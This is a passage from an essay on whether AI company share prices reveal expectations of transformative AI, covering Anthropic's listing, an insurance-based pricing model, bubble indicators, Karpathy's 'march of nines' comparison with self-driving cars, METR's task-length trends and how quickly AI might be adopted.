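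Chow and colleagues also pointed out that the company that develops transformative AI might not be listed. That objection is weaker now that investors can buy shares in Anthropic. The BBC called it the first purely AI-focused company to sell shares to the public, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). But OpenAI remains private, and buying shares in Alphabet or Microsoft still means investing in their many other businesses.

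Finally, transformative AI would raise interest rates as well as profits. A share that pays $1 a year forever is worth $20 at a discount rate of 5%. If AI quadruples the payment to $4 but raises the rate to 25%, the share is worth only $16. A reader of the essay suggested comparing AI shares with other shares, since higher interest rates affect both. This comparison, which resembles the one between contractors after the Challenger disaster, solves the interest-rate problem but fails if investors have some special reason to want AI shares.

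### AI shares as insurance

Investors may want AI shares as protection against being made poorer by AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes an economy in which a sudden leap in AI raises total output by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Under the paper's assumptions about how much people dislike risk, an extra dollar becomes 3.2 times as valuable to the household. AI companies' dividends also grow 3.2-fold in the leap, so AI shares pay most when the household most needs money. People will pay more for such shares than the expected dividends alone would justify, just as they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

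The table shows how many years of dividends investors would pay for each kind of share, if the leap carries no risk of extinction.

| Chance of a leap each year | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

A 1% yearly chance of a leap in AI, or just under 10% over a decade, is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others. If one leap in five caused extinction, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.7, because AI shares can't insure investors against extinction.

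These numbers are unsuitable for estimating a probability from actual prices, because Wachter and Wachter report that the American stock market trades at about 94 times dividends, far above anything in the table. AI also generated most of Chen's paper from his outline, and he says that one of its results is wrong as written, though that result concerns whether households would try to block AI and does not affect these prices. The basic mechanism is still plausible, and it means that an observer who ignores it will overestimate how likely investors think a leap is.

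Pástor and Veronesi's theory of rising risk works in the opposite direction. According to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), it implies that AI shares will become cheaper relative to profits as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Economists therefore disagree even about whether AI shares should become more or less expensive as transformative AI approaches.

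### Goldfarb and Kirsch's four factors

AI clearly meets three of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble: uncertainty, pure-play companies and a shared story. It is uncertain who will profit, since Research Affiliates expects cheaper rivals, suppliers and regulators to reduce the laboratories' margins. Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, a pure play, and OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027. The story that machines will soon do most human work is about as compelling as investment stories get, and ChatGPT's release was its dramatic event.

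The evidence on the fourth condition, novice investors, is mixed. One participant in the online discussion *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in* thought novice involvement was far below its 2000 peak and closer to its 1998 level. Faisal reports that one financial adviser could not interest a single wealthy client in OpenAI's funding round, which does not suggest a frenzy. But Anthropic's listing makes it much easier for novices to invest.

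Even a clear verdict on AI company valuations would apply only to share prices, not to what AI can do. Goldfarb's 2019 warning about self-driving cars largely proved right when the listed start-ups collapsed, but anyone who read it as a forecast that the cars would not work would have been wrong.

### From a perfect drive to a product

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has made the best-known case for applying the lessons of self-driving cars to AI. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a ride in one of Google's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close, but the public had to wait about six years for it.

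Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is one nine of reliability, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. He thinks each further nine takes about as much work as the one before, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the start. He said about five years at Tesla added two or three nines.

His rule fits Waymo's history well. Suppose the car he rode in would have crashed once every 1,000 miles. To match the human average of one crash every 526,000 miles, it needed to improve 526-fold, or by 2.7 nines. At Tesla's pace that would take between four and a half and seven years, and Waymo opened to the public after about six. The match is partly luck, since nobody knows how reliable the car was in 2014. If it would have crashed every 100 miles, it would have taken six to nine years.

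How far this applies to AI depends on how much harm a mistake does. A chatbot that drafts a letter badly one time in ten is still useful, because the user can read the draft and fix it. Companies could therefore sell AI that was 90% reliable, which was not enough for a robotaxi, and this largely explains why AI revenue is already so large. Karpathy argues, however, that important software resembles driving, because one error can expose millions of people's personal data.

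AI also needs to be more reliable as people give it longer tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without an error only 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will do so 90% of the time. Replacing an employee therefore takes much more reliability than assisting one, just as a driverless car must be much more reliable than a driver-assistance system.

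AI may be adding nines of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) faster than self-driving cars did. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Sarma and colleagues cite its finding that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the task length for the best public models at up to 27 hours.

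If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, one that completes half of all 27-hour tasks will complete 99% of 23-minute tasks. Adding a nine of reliability at any given task length, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires cutting the failure rate tenfold, which takes about a year at the current rate of improvement. Tesla's team needed roughly two years for each nine. This suggests that AI could add nines about twice as fast as Tesla's team did, though the comparison is rough and METR's tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers.

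### How quickly AI can spread

Patel raised two further differences. He argued that much of the work on cars went into basic perception and common sense, which AI models can now apply to every new task, so using them in a new field might be more like taking a robotaxi to a new city than inventing the robotaxi. Karpathy was not sure how much of this carries over without extra work. Patel also pointed out that serving another user costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

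Adoption figures suggest that AI software can spread faster than self-driving cars. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, whereas Waymo needed about four years after opening to the public to reach 100,000 rides a week. AI companies don't need a permit or a fleet in each city. But they do need data centres, chips and electricity, and Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments shows how much physical construction it takes to sell software on this scale.

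People can also start using a technology long before it changes the economy. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, because companies must reorganise their work, regulators must adapt, and workers and the public may resist. At a discount rate of 10%, a payoff that arrives 20 years late is worth 85% less, so slow adoption could cause large losses even for investors who correctly forecast what AI would be able to do.

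Sarma and colleagues doubt that the historical delays will repeat exactly, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and capable AI may help with its own adoption. Slow adoption may also matter less to forecasters of AI than to investors. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* objects that even ten years is not much time, and that a gradual transition leads to the same outcome. A delay that would eliminate most of Anthropic's share price might give a government only a little more time to prepare for transformative AI.

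### Low prices can mislead too

Self-driving share prices collapsed in 2022 while Waymo's service was growing, so a crash in AI company valuations could also be misleading about the technology's progress. Most people who cite self-driving cars as a lesson for AI are thinking of the missed dates, which are a warning about excessive optimism.

Even careful forecasters can remember only the failures in this record and forget the successes. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps to get a 0.4% chance. As evidence of his judgement, Allyn-Feuer cited his 2016 prediction that cars able to drive themselves in limited areas would not be commercialised, or close to it, by 2021. The carmakers that had promised such cars failed to deliver them, but Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public since October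 2020.

A fall in AI shares could mislead people in the same way. Faisal reports that, before Anthropic's share sale, many expected the company to be worth $2 trillion. OpenAI has had to accept a lower valuation than it wanted. Ortutay attributes investors' anxiety partly to the removal of Nvidia's chief executive over a personal scandal, possible regulation by the next Congress and public hostility to AI. None of these causes is evidence that the models have stopped improving, and METR's measurements from the same weeks show that they were improving faster than before.

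A crash could still slow AI more than it slowed Waymo, which kept expanding in 2022 because Alphabet funded it. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside investors, and Ortutay expects Anthropic to run out of cash quickly if it cannot raise more. If their valuations fell by 80%, they might have to cancel data centres and train smaller models, while Alphabet could keep funding its own AI from its search profits.
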